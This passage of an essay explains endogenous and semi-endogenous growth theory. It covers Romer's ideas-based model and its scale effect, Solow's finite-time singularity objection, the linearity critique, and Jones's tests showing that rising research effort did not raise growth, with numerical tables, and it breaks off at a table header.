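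The last row comes from a separate test on growth between 1960 and 1985. In the larger samples, poor countries grew no faster on average than rich ones, which Romer and Lucas had taken as evidence against diminishing returns. But Solow's model predicts only that each country approaches its own long-run path, which depends on how much it invests. Among countries with similar investment, schooling and population growth, the poorer ones did grow faster. If the gap between a country and its own path shrinks by 2% a year, it halves in about 35 years, whereas the simplest AK model predicts that it doesn't shrink at all.

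Countries with better technology may also invest more, in which case the estimated exponents are too high because they include some of the effect of technology. Lasting differences in technology would also hide some of the convergence. Both errors would make the data look more like an AK economy, so correcting them would strengthen the case against AK. The measure of schooling is a more serious weakness because it covers only the share of working-age people in secondary school, and leaves out primary schools, universities and teachers.

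A more serious difficulty is that poor countries may catch up by copying technology rather than because capital has diminishing returns. Romer (1994), in *The Origins of Endogenous Growth*, described a model by Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin in which knowledge spreads slowly from leading countries to followers. The speed of convergence then depends mainly on how fast knowledge spreads, so economists cannot infer the exponents on capital and labour from it. The estimates from income levels avoid this problem, but they assume that differences in technology are unrelated to investment.

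None of this tests whether research drives growth. Mankiw and colleagues took technical progress as given and assumed it was the same in every country. They allowed that the new growth models might correctly explain worldwide technical progress.

### Ideas that many people can use at once

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, started by distinguishing ideas from everything else an economy uses. A machine or an hour of work is rival, meaning one firm's use of it prevents another's. A design is nonrival, so once it exists, any number of factories can use it at the same time. Skills are rival, even though they are intangible. Teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first, whereas copying a design costs almost nothing compared with creating it.

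Increasing returns follow directly. Romer's example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. To double its output, the firm only has to double the rival inputs, by adding a second factory and another 100 workers, because it can reuse the design. If 20,000 hours of engineering would have produced a 30-megabyte drive, then doubling every input, including the design work, gives the firm twice as many drives with one and a half times the capacity, which triples the total storage it produces.

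This brings back the problem of how to pay for research. Once workers and owners of capital are paid what they add to output, nothing is left for whoever produced the design. Solow's model avoids the problem by treating technology as free, and Shell's by having the government pay for it. Romer's 1986 model had firms pay for research, but only by treating their findings as a rival input, a step he later called "sleight of hand". To profit from research, firms must be able to charge more than the cost of production.

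The 1990 model gives them patents. Romer distinguished unskilled labour from human capital, but the mechanism is easier to see with one kind of worker. Output depends on L_Y production workers and on A different kinds of machine, where x_i is the quantity of the i-th kind:

Y = L_Y^(1−α) (x_1^α + x_2^α + … + x_A^α)

Each kind of machine has diminishing returns. If the economy divides its capital K equally among them, each x is K/A, and the equation becomes

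Y = K^α (A L_Y)^(1−α)

which is Solow's production function with the number of designs in place of the level of technology. With α at one third, doubling the number of designs raises output by 59% even if capital and labour stay the same, because the capital now spreads over twice as many kinds of machine.

The owner of a patent is the only supplier of that machine and rents it out at 1/α times its cost. Firms compete to buy patents and bid the price up to the present value of all future profits. At an interest rate of 5%, a patent that earns $1 million a year forever sells for $20 million. That money pays the researchers, and because anyone can enter the business, the profit only just covers the cost of research.

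The last equation describes research itself:

dA/dt = δ L_A A

L_A is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. (Romer measured research effort by human capital, not headcount.) A appears on the right-hand side because a patent stops others from making the machine but not from studying it. A modern engineer therefore invents more than an engineer with the same years of training did a century ago, because there are more inventions to build on. Inventors collect the profits from their own machines but get nothing for the help they give to later inventors.

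### The scale effect

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δL_A. If a fraction s of the workforce L does research, then L_A = sL. On a balanced growth path capital keeps pace with output, so output per worker grows at the same rate as technology:

growth = δ s L

Suppose that 1% of a workforce of 100 million does research and growth is 2% a year. If the research share rises to 2%, growth rises to 4% and stays there. In an AK economy, more investment of any kind raises growth permanently, but in research-based models only more research does.

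Doubling the workforce with the research share unchanged also raises growth to 4%. This is the scale effect, in which a larger economy has a permanently higher growth rate as well as a higher income. The effect comes from nonrivalry combined with the exponent of 1 on A. Twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas, and each idea helps everyone, however many people there are.

So far s has been fixed, but in Romer's model people choose between research and production, and move until both pay the same wage. With one kind of labour, his conditions lead to

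g = (αδL − ρ)/(α + σ)

If α is one third, ρ is 3%, σ is 1 and δL is set so that growth is 2%, about 12% of the workforce does research. Doubling the workforce raises that share to 18% and more than triples growth, to 6.25%. An economy with half the original workforce would do no research and would not grow. Romer thought this might help explain stagnation in prehistory and in the poorest countries of his own day.

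As in the 1986 model, the market produces too little research, here partly because patent holders capture only part of what their machines are worth to users. In the example, the best growth rate for society would be 14% a year, with over four fifths of the workforce in research. This result, which nobody would recommend in practice, comes from assuming that research never gets harder however much of it people do.

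In Romer's model, new machines never replace old ones, which he admitted was unrealistic. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt (1992) and Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman (1991) reached the same equation by modelling research that improves existing products or techniques, so that a new version can make the old one obsolete. Suppose each improvement makes a product 5% better, and researchers produce one every two and a half years. Quality then rises by about 2% a year. With twice as many researchers, improvements arrive twice as often and growth doubles. The exponent of 1 is still there, as the assumption that the next 5% improvement takes no more research than the last one did.

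In all three models, the growth rate is proportional to the amount of research, so Jones (1998), in *Growth*, treated them as one model when discussing their long-run behaviour. They differ in other ways, including in who gains and loses from an invention.

### What happens when the workforce grows

Romer held the population and total human capital constant, and said that he fixed human capital "largely for technical reasons". Without this assumption the model has no balanced growth path. If the workforce grows at a rate n and the research share stays the same, the growth rate of technology also grows at n:

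g(t) = g(0) e^(nt)

A(t) = exp[(g(0)/n)(e^(nt) − 1)]

The table starts from growth of 2% and lets the workforce grow by 1% a year. A is 1 in year 0.

| Year | Workforce (year 0 = 1) | Growth rate | A with a growing workforce | A with a constant workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| 70 | 2.0 | 4.0% | 7.6 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 5.4% | 31 | 7.4 |
| 200 | 7.4 | 14.8% | about 350,000 | 55 |
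| 300 | 20 | 40% | about 4 × 10^16 | 403 |

Growth is explosive, since the rate eventually passes any limit. But the formula for A gives a finite number at every date, so there is no singularity. Eliminating time from the two formulas gives

dA/dt = A (g(0) + n log A)

which has the same form as Ord's example. The absence of a singularity depends on a workforce that grows at its own steady rate. If better technology also made the number of researchers grow faster, A could reach infinity in finite time.

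Unlike the 1986 model, this one puts no ceiling on the growth rate, but the rate rises only while research effort rises. Romer wrote that a fuller analysis could include the historical increases in labour and human capital, but that human capital must eventually approach an upper bound because lifespans are limited and a stationary population does not grow. The growth rate would then level off too. A distant bound on human capital does little to restrict a forecast of the next century, though. The number of researchers had been rising for decades, and the model implies that the growth rate should have risen with it. Jones (1995) tested this prediction and rejected it.

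### What Romer wanted the model for

In 1990 Romer wanted to explain how other variables affect the rate of technical progress, not to forecast growth in the distant future. He argued that what happens at very high levels of A matters little for that question. He acknowledged that the exponent of 1 on A is what makes unbounded growth possible, so that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result of the model". With diminishing returns to A, people would gradually leave research for production and growth would slow. He chose the exponent partly because it made the mathematics easy and partly because he saw no recent evidence that research opportunities were running out. He called this an empirical question that theory could not settle.

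Romer wanted his model to answer questions about policy. In it, a subsidy for hiring researchers raises growth permanently. So does a lower interest rate, because research costs money now and brings in revenue later. A subsidy for buying machines, which is very effective at raising growth in an AK economy, has no effect on growth in Romer's model because it makes skilled people more valuable in production and in research by the same amount, so they don't move from one to the other. Romer warned that the two effects cancel exactly because of the particular equations he used, and that with other equations the subsidy could raise or lower growth. But he thought that a country with too many lawyers and too few engineers would gain little from subsidising machines.

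Trade was the other main application. If two identical countries combine their markets and share their ideas, the research workforce doubles and both grow faster. Romer could also answer the objection that China and India should have been growing fastest. In his model growth depends on human capital, not population, so a large, poor country still gains by trading with skilled ones. As evidence he cited Kenneth Sokoloff's study of American patents in the early nineteenth century, which found that patenting rose sharply in counties near a new canal or a newly dredged river. This is good evidence that people invent more when they can sell to a larger market, but much weaker evidence for the scale effect, because more patents need not mean a permanently higher growth rate.

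In his 1994 account, Romer recalled that his original work had started from the observation that growth rates had risen over history. But he said that a growth theory should rest on five other facts: an economy has many firms, many people can use a discovery at once, firms can replicate physical production, technical progress comes from what people do, and many inventors earn monopoly profits. He regretted helping to turn the debate towards regressions on physical capital, and hoped that economists could now advise on research subsidies, patents, and how a country like the Philippines could best get access to existing knowledge.

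In the same article, he explains why he settled on steady growth. He knew that the exponent of 1 was a fragile assumption, and that William Nordhaus and Kenneth Arrow had used exponents below 1 in the 1960s for that reason. But he had shown in 1986 that a more complicated model could keep output and growth finite with an exponent above 1, and he believed he could do the same for the new model if he had to. He therefore saw "every reason to work with the simple special case whenever possible". Solow, writing in the same issue of the journal, was less willing to accept the special case.

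## Solow's 1994 objection: infinite output in finite time

Solow was mainly attacking the AK models, which produce lasting growth by assuming constant returns to capital, broadly defined to include skills. He described them as a return to "generalized Domar", with "sophisticated bells and whistles". In 1956 he had rejected the Harrod-Domar model for leaving the economy on a "knife-edge", and he now argued that the AK models had a knife-edge of their own.

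Lucas had shown that slightly diminishing returns would prevent lasting growth in his model. Solow added that slightly increasing returns would damage the model just as much, because output would become infinite at a definite date. He spelled this out because he had not seen anyone acknowledge it.

### The calculation

Hold labour constant and let output be Y = K^(1+h), where h is a small positive number. If households save a fraction s of output, then

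dK/dt = s K^(1+h)

This is the equation dA/dt = k A^r with capital in place of technology and r equal to 1 + h, so capital reaches infinity after 1/(s h K^h) years, where K is its starting value. Since K/Y equals 1/K^h,

years to infinite output = (K/Y)/(s h)

with K and Y measured at the start.

Solow set h at 0.05, so a 20% increase in capital raises output by slightly more than 21%. This is so close to constant returns that economists might not detect the difference. With a saving rate of 10% and capital equal to one year's output, the formula gives 1/(0.1 × 0.05), or 200 years, until Germany or France would have infinite output. A growing labour force would shorten that time.

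Solow called a capital-output ratio of one conservative, but a higher ratio delays the date of infinite output. If capital is three times yearly output, output becomes infinite after 600 years. The ratio matters because sY/K is capital's initial growth rate, and the time to infinite output is 1 divided by the product of h and that rate. With Solow's figures, capital initially grows at 10% a year, which is implausible for a rich country. A ratio of three lowers this to 3.3%.

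Solow's argument still holds after the correction, because he did not mean the date as a forecast. He wrote that the calculation should "never be taken literally". He was answering the obvious reply that the explosion may be a million years off and so need not worry anyone. With his figures, a delay of a million years requires an h of 0.00001, and nobody could tell an exponent of 1.00001 from 1. The model therefore needs returns that are practically constant, and Solow compared counting on such a coincidence to believing in the tooth fairy.

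Solow also claimed more broadly that capital reaches infinity in finite time whenever output per unit of capital rises with capital. Growiec (2010) points out in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities* that this is wrong, using a counterexample of the same form as Ord's, dA/dt = A log A. Solow had partly conceded the point in a footnote, and the error does not affect his calculation, which uses a power of K.

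### A model for the next century

The table shows the growth rate of output in three economies that differ only in the exponent on capital. Each saves 10% of its output and starts with capital worth three times yearly output.

| Year | Exponent 0.95 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| 50 | 2.9% | 3.3% | 3.8% |
| 100 | 2.7% | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| 300 | 2.1% | 3.3% | 7.0% |
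| 500 | 1.7% | 3.3% | 21% |
| 590 | 1.6% | 3.3% | 210% |

With an exponent of 1.05, output becomes infinite in year 600, but for several decades the economy looks much like those with exponents of 1 and 0.95. After 50 years, output is 17% higher with an exponent of 1.05 than with an exponent of 1, and 14% lower with an exponent of 0.95. A war or a long depression could hide differences of that size.

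Solow treated the infinity as proof that the exponent on capital can't be above 1. It is hard to dispute that the exponent can't stay above 1 forever, but it could still be above 1 today. Returns to capital could increase slightly for a century and then diminish once land or energy ran short, without output ever becoming infinite. An exponent of 1.05 would then be correct for that century, even though extending it to year 600 gives an impossible result.

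The objection therefore weakens claims about the indefinite future, such as Rebelo's result that a tax on investment permanently lowers growth. It is much less useful for choosing an exponent for the next 50 years, which depends on measurement. Solow thought the measurements also went against constant returns, and cited Mankiw and colleagues, who estimated a combined exponent of about 0.6 for physical and human capital. With that exponent, output growth in the same economy would fall from 2% to 1.2% within 50 years. If these estimates are right, the exponent on broad capital is far below the 1 that AK models require, which is a stronger objection to those models than the singularity.

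Temple (2003), in *The Long-Run Implications of Growth Theories*, argues that economists pay too much attention to the long run and therefore worry too much about knife-edge assumptions. In a passage Growiec quotes, Temple says restrictive assumptions are useful because they let economists leave out whatever is irrelevant to their question. Growiec grants that a small error in a parameter may do little harm over a limited period, but he sees no general way to tell whether a model will go badly wrong in 5 years or in 555.

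### The linearity critique

Complaints about exact assumptions of this kind go back to the 1960s. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, calls them the linearity critique and applies it to Solow's own model. Any model of steady exponential growth needs a linear equation, dX/dt = gX, in which g is constant. X is capital in the AK models, skill in Lucas's model and the stock of ideas in Romer's 1990 model. In Solow's model X is technology, and Solow gave no reason why its equation should be linear.

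Solow had partly answered this in 1994, when he wrote that an exogenous rate of progress need not be constant. His model can accommodate a g that drifts from 2% to 1.5% and back without dramatic effects. But it cannot accommodate an exponent of 1.05 on A, which would produce a singularity just as surely as an exponent of 1.05 on capital does.

Jones proposed asking which variable X most plausibly follows a linear equation, meaning that if X doubled and people's behaviour stayed the same, the yearly addition to X would double too. Machines don't fit, because capital's share of income suggests an exponent of about one third, and raising it to the 1 that linearity requires would take large spillovers between firms, of exactly the right size. Skill is little better, because someone who studies ten hours a week probably learns about as much whether they start out highly skilled or not. For ideas,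 Jones saw a case for an exponent below zero, if the easy discoveries come first, or above zero, if old discoveries help with new ones, but little reason to pick 1.

That leaves people. If each person's chances of having children and of dying stay the same, a population twice as large has twice as many births and twice as many deaths:

dN/dt = (b − d)N

where N is population, b the birth rate and d the death rate. In *Population and Ideas*, Jones had called it a fact of nature that people reproduce in proportion to their number. By 2004 he was claiming only that population growth was the "least objectionable" place for the linear equation. When he fed the observed growth of population into a model of research, it produced sustained exponential growth with an exponent on ideas below 1, so the model needed no second piece of luck.

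Solow was not persuaded. In comments published in 2003, which Growiec quotes, he replied that birth rates probably depend on population size, and that fertility in rich societies is "surely a social phenomenon". Environmental and social pressures can also produce a logistic curve, on which a population grows almost exponentially while small and then levels off. Biologists use this curve for animal populations, and Growiec asks whether people are so different.

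A more awkward problem is that even if the equation is exactly linear, nothing in it makes b larger than d. Jones admitted this in a footnote and later reported fertility rates that show why it matters: 1.8 children per woman in the United States, 1.7 in China, 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. Rates below about two imply that the population eventually shrinks. If the number of researchers falls by 1% a year for ever, all future research adds up to only 100 times the current year's. Even in Romer's 1990 model, which assumes unusually high returns to research, technology that starts out growing at 2% a year would then never rise above 7.4 times its present level. Jones found a believable reason for the equation to be linear, but linearity gives steady growth only while the population keeps growing.

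### Constant returns in the limit

Dalgaard and Kreiner (2003), in *Endogenous Growth*, replied to both Solow and Jones that growth can last without exactly constant returns. They argued that lasting growth depends on the growth rate of knowledge approaching some positive number as knowledge accumulates. The rate may approach that number from above or below, or fluctuate on the way.

One case of their main example is

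dA/dt = (√(bA) + √(cL))²

where b and c are constants and L is the number of workers. It has the same form as the production function in Solow's 1956 paper that allowed growth without technical progress. Suppose b is 1% and growth starts at 4%. By the time A has quadrupled, growth has slowed to 2.25%, and when A is 100 times its starting value growth is 1.21%. It never falls below 1%, even if the workforce is constant. Research has diminishing returns to existing knowledge throughout, yet growth continues at an almost steady rate.

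The result depends on how easily knowledge can substitute for researchers. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which is 2 in this equation. Growth continues with a constant workforce if the elasticity is above 1, but depends on population if it is below 1. Dalgaard and Kreiner saw little hope of estimating the elasticity from data, and concluded that nobody could say which kind of model was more realistic.

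This removes the need for one exact value of the elasticity. But once A is very large, the equation is practically dA/dt = bA, so it is linear in the limit, where Jones had said models need linearity. Dalgaard and Kreiner also assume away explosive growth. In their example the long-run growth rate is b however many people do research, so a research subsidy could not raise it permanently, and the example gives up much of what Romer wanted from a model of research.

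Growiec's 2010 paper suggests that the search for a model without a knife-edge is hopeless. He had earlier shown that exponential growth needs an exact condition, and the paper extends this result to any pattern chosen in advance, such as a logistic curve. He also proves that an arbitrarily small change to any model with unbounded growth can make it level off or reach infinity in finite time. For example, suppose dX/dt = 0.02X and X starts at 1. Adding a term of one millionth of X² raises the initial growth rate from 2% to only 2.0001%, but X becomes infinite after 495 years. Subtracting the same term instead makes X level off at 20,000.

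One reading Growiec offers of his theorems is that if every growth model is this fragile, fragility alone cannot be a reason to reject one of them. Another is that all models designed to reproduce large-scale patterns are flawed, and that economists should build up from data on individual people and firms. He does not choose between them. Still, his extra term, which no economist has any reason to include, differs from Solow's h. The exponent on capital is already in the model, its true value is uncertain, and economists try to measure it. A theory that fails unless such a number takes one exact value needs an argument for that value, and the AK models didn't have a good one.

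### What Solow wanted instead

Solow expected the new theory's value to come from its attempt to explain innovation, which he credited Romer's 1990 paper with starting. He also welcomed the theory's use of monopolistic competition, in which each firm has some power over its own price. He thought Aghion and Howitt had given "some precision" to the old idea of creative destruction, though he wanted the theory to allow for inventions that make earlier ones more valuable. He saw great merit in Alwyn Young's attempt to include improvements that come from production workers, engineers and customers rather than research departments.

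Solow warned that growth theorists often slip in a favourable assumption and then admire the result. Suppose firms produce one innovation a year. If each innovation raises productivity by 2%, productivity grows at 2% a year, and doubling research raises that rate to 4% permanently. If each instead adds a fixed 0.02 to a productivity level that starts at 1, growth slows to 1% after 50 years. Doubling research makes the rate at that point 1.3%, but growth still keeps falling towards zero. Solow did not know which assumption was better, but he objected to choosing the first for the result it gives, since that is "no more than to assume the more powerful conclusion".

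Solow wanted to settle the question with evidence, but found little that economists could use. Fields of research open and close unpredictably, and projects often end with discoveries that nobody was looking for. He suspected that the models of innovation at the time, though ingenious, were "too mechanical". He suggested looking for workable hypotheses in case studies, business histories and interviews. In 1995 Jones instead used national statistics to compare growth in the number of scientists and engineers with productivity growth.

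## Jones's 1995 tests and his revised model

In both the AK models and the research-based models of 1990–1992, which differ on what drives growth, a permanent rise in some variable that governments can influence raises the growth rate permanently. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, pointed out that several of these variables had been rising in rich countries since about 1950. People stayed in school longer, countries traded more, and firms bought more equipment and hired more scientists. By the models' logic, growth should have risen unless something else had pulled it down by the same amount, which Jones thought would be an "astonishing coincidence". He checked first whether growth had risen, and then whether its supposed causes had.

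### The trend in growth

Jones found that a forecast made in 1929, by fitting a constant growth rate to US income per person since 1880, would have overestimated income in 1987 by only about 5%. Growth averaged 1.81% a year from 1880 to 1929 and 1.75% from 1929 to 1987. Leaving out the Depression and the Second World War makes little difference, since the average from 1950 to 1987 was 1.91%. In a regression on the yearly figures, the growth rate rose by only 0.013 percentage points per decade.

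The pattern was less clear in fourteen other rich countries. In six of them (Australia, Austria, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom), growth was significantly faster after 1950 than between 1900 and 1929. All of these except Australia had suffered badly in the war, and Jones attributed the change mainly to rebuilding, because new machines raise output most where the old ones have been destroyed. Rebuilding raises growth only temporarily, and growth did slow again. Japan's average growth rate was 4 percentage points higher after 1950 than before 1930, but the rate then fell by about 0.18 points a year until 1988.

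### Investment rose and growth did not

Jones next looked at investment, the driving force in the AK models. The table shows its share of national output, in per cent.

| | Total, 1950–54 | Total, 1985–88 | Equipment, 1950–54 | Equipment, 1985–88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 18.4 | 23.7 | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| Germany | 26.1 | 23.6 | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| Japan | 16.1 | 29.6 | 3.4 | 9.8 |
| United Kingdom | 12.1 | 18.8 | 4.8 | 7.5 |
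| United States | 16.5 | 18.1 | 4.4 | 7.2 |

In an AK economy whose capital is worth four years' output, raising the share of output invested by one percentage point permanently adds a quarter of a point to growth. Rising investment should therefore have increased growth by about 1.7 points in the United Kingdom and 3.4 points in Japan. But British growth had no trend between 1950 and 1988, and Japanese growth fell.

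The figures for total investment are less damaging elsewhere. Germany's share fell, and the American share rose by less than two points. Jones noted that even this small rise might be misleading, because firms had moved from buildings towards machines, which need replacing more often. He therefore put more weight on equipment investment, which earlier studies had linked most closely to growth. Its share rose in all five countries, and the upward trend was statistically significant in 11 of the 14 countries with data.

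Schooling and openness to trade are unlikely to have offset the effect of investment, since both were rising and should have added to growth. Oil shocks could have offset it, but over the whole period from 1950 to 1988 energy prices rose more slowly than consumer prices in general.

Jones also estimated how long extra investment affects growth, using yearly data for 15 countries. When he allowed for a permanent effect, he found no sign of one. He then assumed that the effect eventually disappears and measured how long this takes. After a permanent one-point rise in the investment share, growth was about 0.8 points higher in the same year, but the effect had almost disappeared after six years. By then income per person was about 1.1% higher. Solow's model gives a long-run gain of 1.3% if the capital share is a quarter and 2% if it is a third, so the estimate is plausible, if slightly low.

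A good year for the economy also encourages firms to invest, which would exaggerate the estimate of investment's immediate effect on growth. Jones therefore repeated the calculation with the immediate effect fixed at 11 different values, from zero up to his original estimate. The effect on growth still vanished within about seven years. He concluded that investment affects growth for at most eight to ten years, so the AK models are misleading even as approximations.

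Such a short horizon does not fit Solow's model very well either. Suppose an economy closes 2% of the gap to its long-run path each year, as Mankiw and colleagues estimated for the OECD. Investment that eventually adds 2% to income then adds only 0.04 points to growth in the first year, and smaller amounts for decades afterwards. Regressions on volatile yearly data could easily miss such a small effect. Jones's estimates are good evidence against a large and lasting effect of investment on growth, but much weaker evidence that the effect is completely gone after ten years.

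### Five times the researchers

The evidence against the research-based models is more striking. The United States had fewer than 200,000 scientists and engineers doing research and development in 1950, and almost one million by the late 1980s. In Romer's 1990 equation, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers, so a fivefold rise should have raised TFP growth from 1% a year to 5%. US TFP growth showed no upward trend.

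The number of Japanese researchers rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987, while Japan's TFP growth fell. France also had a growing number of researchers and falling TFP growth, and in Germany TFP growth had no clear trend. Inflation-adjusted spending on research rose similarly. Even allowing for delays between research and its results, the estimated long-run effect of more researchers on TFP growth was zero or negative.

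Comparing each country's growth with its own research may be a mistake, since ideas cross borders quickly and American growth may depend on research in the whole world. Jones replied that research had expanded in all four countries, so their combined total had risen too, and adding more countries was unlikely to change that. His reply is convincing about the direction of the trend, but it does not show how much growth should have risen, because the world total may have grown faster or more slowly than the American one. The official count also leaves out people who invent things without having a research job. If laboratories partly replaced such people, true research effort rose by less than the count suggests.

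### How much the test can detect

US growth varies so much from year to year that the 95% confidence interval for the change in the growth rate between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from −1.69 to +1.88 percentage points. The underlying rate could have doubled without the test detecting it, and the accuracy of the forecast from 1929 may be partly luck.

Whether this matters depends on how large a rise each model predicts. The table compares four cases, using the numerical examples from earlier sections.

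| Model | Change in the economy | Predicted rise in US growth |
|---|---|---|
| Romer (1986), with a ceiling of 2.4% | 100 years of accumulating knowledge | about 0.15 points on average |
| AK, capital worth four years' output | total investment share up 1.6 points | 0.4 points |
| Romer (1990), starting at 2% | workforce grows 1% a year for 70 years, same research share | 2 points |
| Romer (1990), starting at 2% | five times as many researchers | 8 points |

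American growth data alone could not reject the first two predictions and would only just reject the third. Only the last prediction is far outside the interval. Jones acknowledged the wide margins of error but thought fairly strong conclusions were still possible, and for the research-based models he was right. Rejecting them depends heavily on the count of researchers, which grew much faster than the workforce as a whole. To reject the AK models, he needed data from the other countries, where investment had risen more.

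Groth (2010), in *A review of innovation-based growth models*, lists three later studies that support Jones's statistical findings and three that partly challenge them.

### Starting in 1800 or in 1880

Romer had found rising growth in data that began in 1700 or 1800, though the American trend was no longer significant when he started the data in 1870. Jones used data from 1880 onwards. He limited his tests to advanced economies because he expected growth to work differently during industrialisation than after it, and he doubted that economists could learn much about industrialisation from the new models.

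A sample that starts in 1800 includes the shift from farming to industry, so it can show that growth has sped up at least once, but not whether growth was still speeding up in the twentieth century.

Starting in 1880 removes that problem and is the better choice for testing whether more investment or more researchers raise growth in an industrial economy. But it leaves out the period in which growth changed most, and a slow acceleration over several centuries would be almost invisible in the remaining 107 years. In the example of Romer's 1986 model, growth rises by an average of about 0.015 points per decade over the first 490 years, practically the same as the 0.013 that Jones estimated for the United States. This match is not evidence for the model, because Jones's estimate is also indistinguishable from zero, but it does mean that his sample is too short to show whether growth speeds up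 over the very long run. His strongest result covers an even shorter period, because the American count of researchers starts in 1950.

### A new equation for ideas

Jones liked the research-based models apart from the scale effect, and wanted to keep their account of firms that innovate for profit. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), published three months after the tests, he proposed a version of Romer's 1990 model with a more general idea production function:

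dA/dt = δ L_A^λ A^φ

As before, A is the stock of ideas, L_A is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. Romer's equation is the special case in which λ and φ both equal 1.

The exponent φ (phi) combines two opposing forces. Researchers build on earlier discoveries, which Jones calls the "standing on shoulders" effect in his 2004 chapter, but they may also find the easiest ideas first. He compares this second force to fishing in a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch makes the next one harder. If the two forces cancel out, φ is zero, and each researcher produces the same number of ideas a year however many already exist. φ is positive if the first force is stronger and negative if the second is.

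A positive φ does not guarantee steady growth. Suppose φ is 0.5 and the stock of ideas quadruples. Each researcher now finds twice as many new ideas a year, but the stock is four times as large, so the same research team produces half the percentage growth it did before. Economists who say that ideas are getting harder to find usually mean this fall in percentage growth per researcher, which happens whenever φ is below 1.

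The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplication, since two laboratories working on the same problem at the same time may make the same discovery. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas, and if λ is 0.5, they produce only 41% more. λ concerns overlap among people working at the same time, whereas φ concerns the effect of past discoveries.

To find the long-run growth rate, divide the equation by A. The growth rate of ideas, g, is

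g = δ L_A^λ A^(φ−1)

Now suppose that the number of researchers grows at the same rate n as the population. The percentage rate at which g itself changes is then

(dg/dt)/g = λn − (1 − φ)g

The first term is the boost from additional researchers. The second is the drag from the growing stock of ideas, and it is larger when growth is faster. If φ is below 1, fast growth creates more drag than the new researchers can overcome, so g falls, and when growth is slow g rises. It settles where the two terms are equal:

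long-run growth = λn/(1 − φ)

On a balanced growth path, income per person grows at this rate too. With population growth of 1% a year, φ = 0.5 and λ = 1, long-run growth is 1%/0.5, or 2% a year. The next table gives the result for other values, keeping population growth at 1%.

| φ | Long-run growth, λ = 1 | Long-run growth, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| 0 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 1% |
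| 0.9 | 10% | 5% |

In Jones's revised model, growth comes from research that people choose to do, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth, a term that Dalgaard and Kreiner trace to Jones.

Population matters because ideas are nonrival. Income per person therefore depends on the total number of ideas, and a larger population produces more of them. Jones reports that William Nordhaus and Edmund Phelps both reached this result in the 1960s without knowing how seriously to take it. Nordhaus called it a "peculiar result", but by 1968 Phelps was convinced, and wrote that even if he could go back and randomly halve the world's past population, he would not, "for fear of losing Mozart in the process".

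The formula looks wrong as a claim about individual countries, because a country does not grow rich simply by having a fast-growing population. Jones answers that Taiwan and China both use ideas from all over the world, so the relevant population is that of the world, or at least of all the countries that do research.

### What was wrong with φ = 1

Setting φ to 1 removes diminishing returns to accumulated ideas. The drag term in the equation for the change in g disappears, leaving only λn, so a growing population makes growth explosive, as in the earlier example of Romer's model with a growing workforce. If φ is above 1, the drag term changes sign and adds to the acceleration, so growth reaches a singularity even with a constant number of researchers.

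Romer and the others avoided the explosion by assuming a constant population. Jones objected that this assumption was false and that the models needed it. He also noted that when φ equals 1, their equation for ideas has the same structure as an AK model, with ideas in place of capital, and therefore depends on the same kind of exact value that Solow had attacked.

Groth rejects the comparison that defenders of φ = 1 sometimes make between it and the usual assumption of constant returns in production. Production has constant returns to capital and labour because a firm can copy its factory, but a second copy of an idea adds nothing. The logic of production therefore gives no reason to prefer an exponent of 1 on A to one of 0.3 or −2.

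Jones's data do not entirely rule out φ = 1, because heavy duplication would have reduced the effect of additional researchers on growth. If λ were 0.5, a fivefold increase in researchers would still have multiplied the growth rate by 2.2. If λ were 0.1, it would have raised growth by only 17%, say from 2% to 2.3%, which nobody could have detected. But a λ of 0.1 means that doubling the number of researchers yields only 7% more ideas, so almost all the additional work would have been wasted. Even with λ that low, a growing population would eventually make growth explosive.

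### Why growth stayed constant

The number of American researchers grew by about 4% a year between 1950 and the late 1980s, much faster than the population. In Jones's model, this can keep economic growth constant for a while, because the economy makes up for ideas becoming harder to find by moving more of its workers into research.

The model also gives a rough value for φ. Growth stays constant if 1 − φ, multiplied by the growth rate of technology, equals λ multiplied by the growth rate of the number of researchers. If technology grew at 2% a year and λ is 1, then 1 − φ is about 2 and φ is about −1. This rough estimate uses only one country's data, and economists have since made better ones. But it shows that a φ of 0.5, which gives a convenient answer in the formula, does not fit the count of researchers unless duplication is severe.

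Jones's revised model also implies that long-run growth may be well below the growth of recent decades. With φ at −1 and population growth of 1%, long-run growth is only 0.5% a year. A rising share of people in research cannot keep growth above that rate forever, because the share would stop rising long before it reached 100%. Education has a similar limit, since people cannot spend their whole lives studying.

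Jones later estimated how much of US growth came from such temporary sources. In a 2002 paper summarised in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, he attributed 30% of growth between 1950 and 1993 to more education and 50% to a worldwide rise in the share of people doing research. Population growth in the countries that produce ideas accounted for only 10 to 20%. These shares depend on the model being right, since an economist who believed that φ = 1 would divide the same growth differently. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022), Jones concluded that US growth had been well above its long-run rate for more than 50 years and could slow markedly.

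### What research subsidies can do

The formula λn/(1 − φ) does not include the saving rate or the share of people in research. A research subsidy therefore cannot change the long-run growth rate in Jones's model, which is in this respect closer to Solow's than to Romer's. Jones saw this as an advantage, because nothing that happened in the United States over the previous century seemed to have permanently changed its growth rate.

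A subsidy can still make a country much richer. Suppose growth is 2% a year, with the population growing at 1%, φ at 0.5 and λ at 1, and the government doubles the share of the workforce in research. Growth immediately rises to 4%, then slowly returns to 2%. The table compares this with Romer's model, where growth rises to 4% and stays there if the workforce is constant.

| Years after the change | Growth rate, φ = 0.5 | Technology relative to no change, φ = 0.5 | Technology relative to no change, φ = 1 |
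|---|---|---|---|
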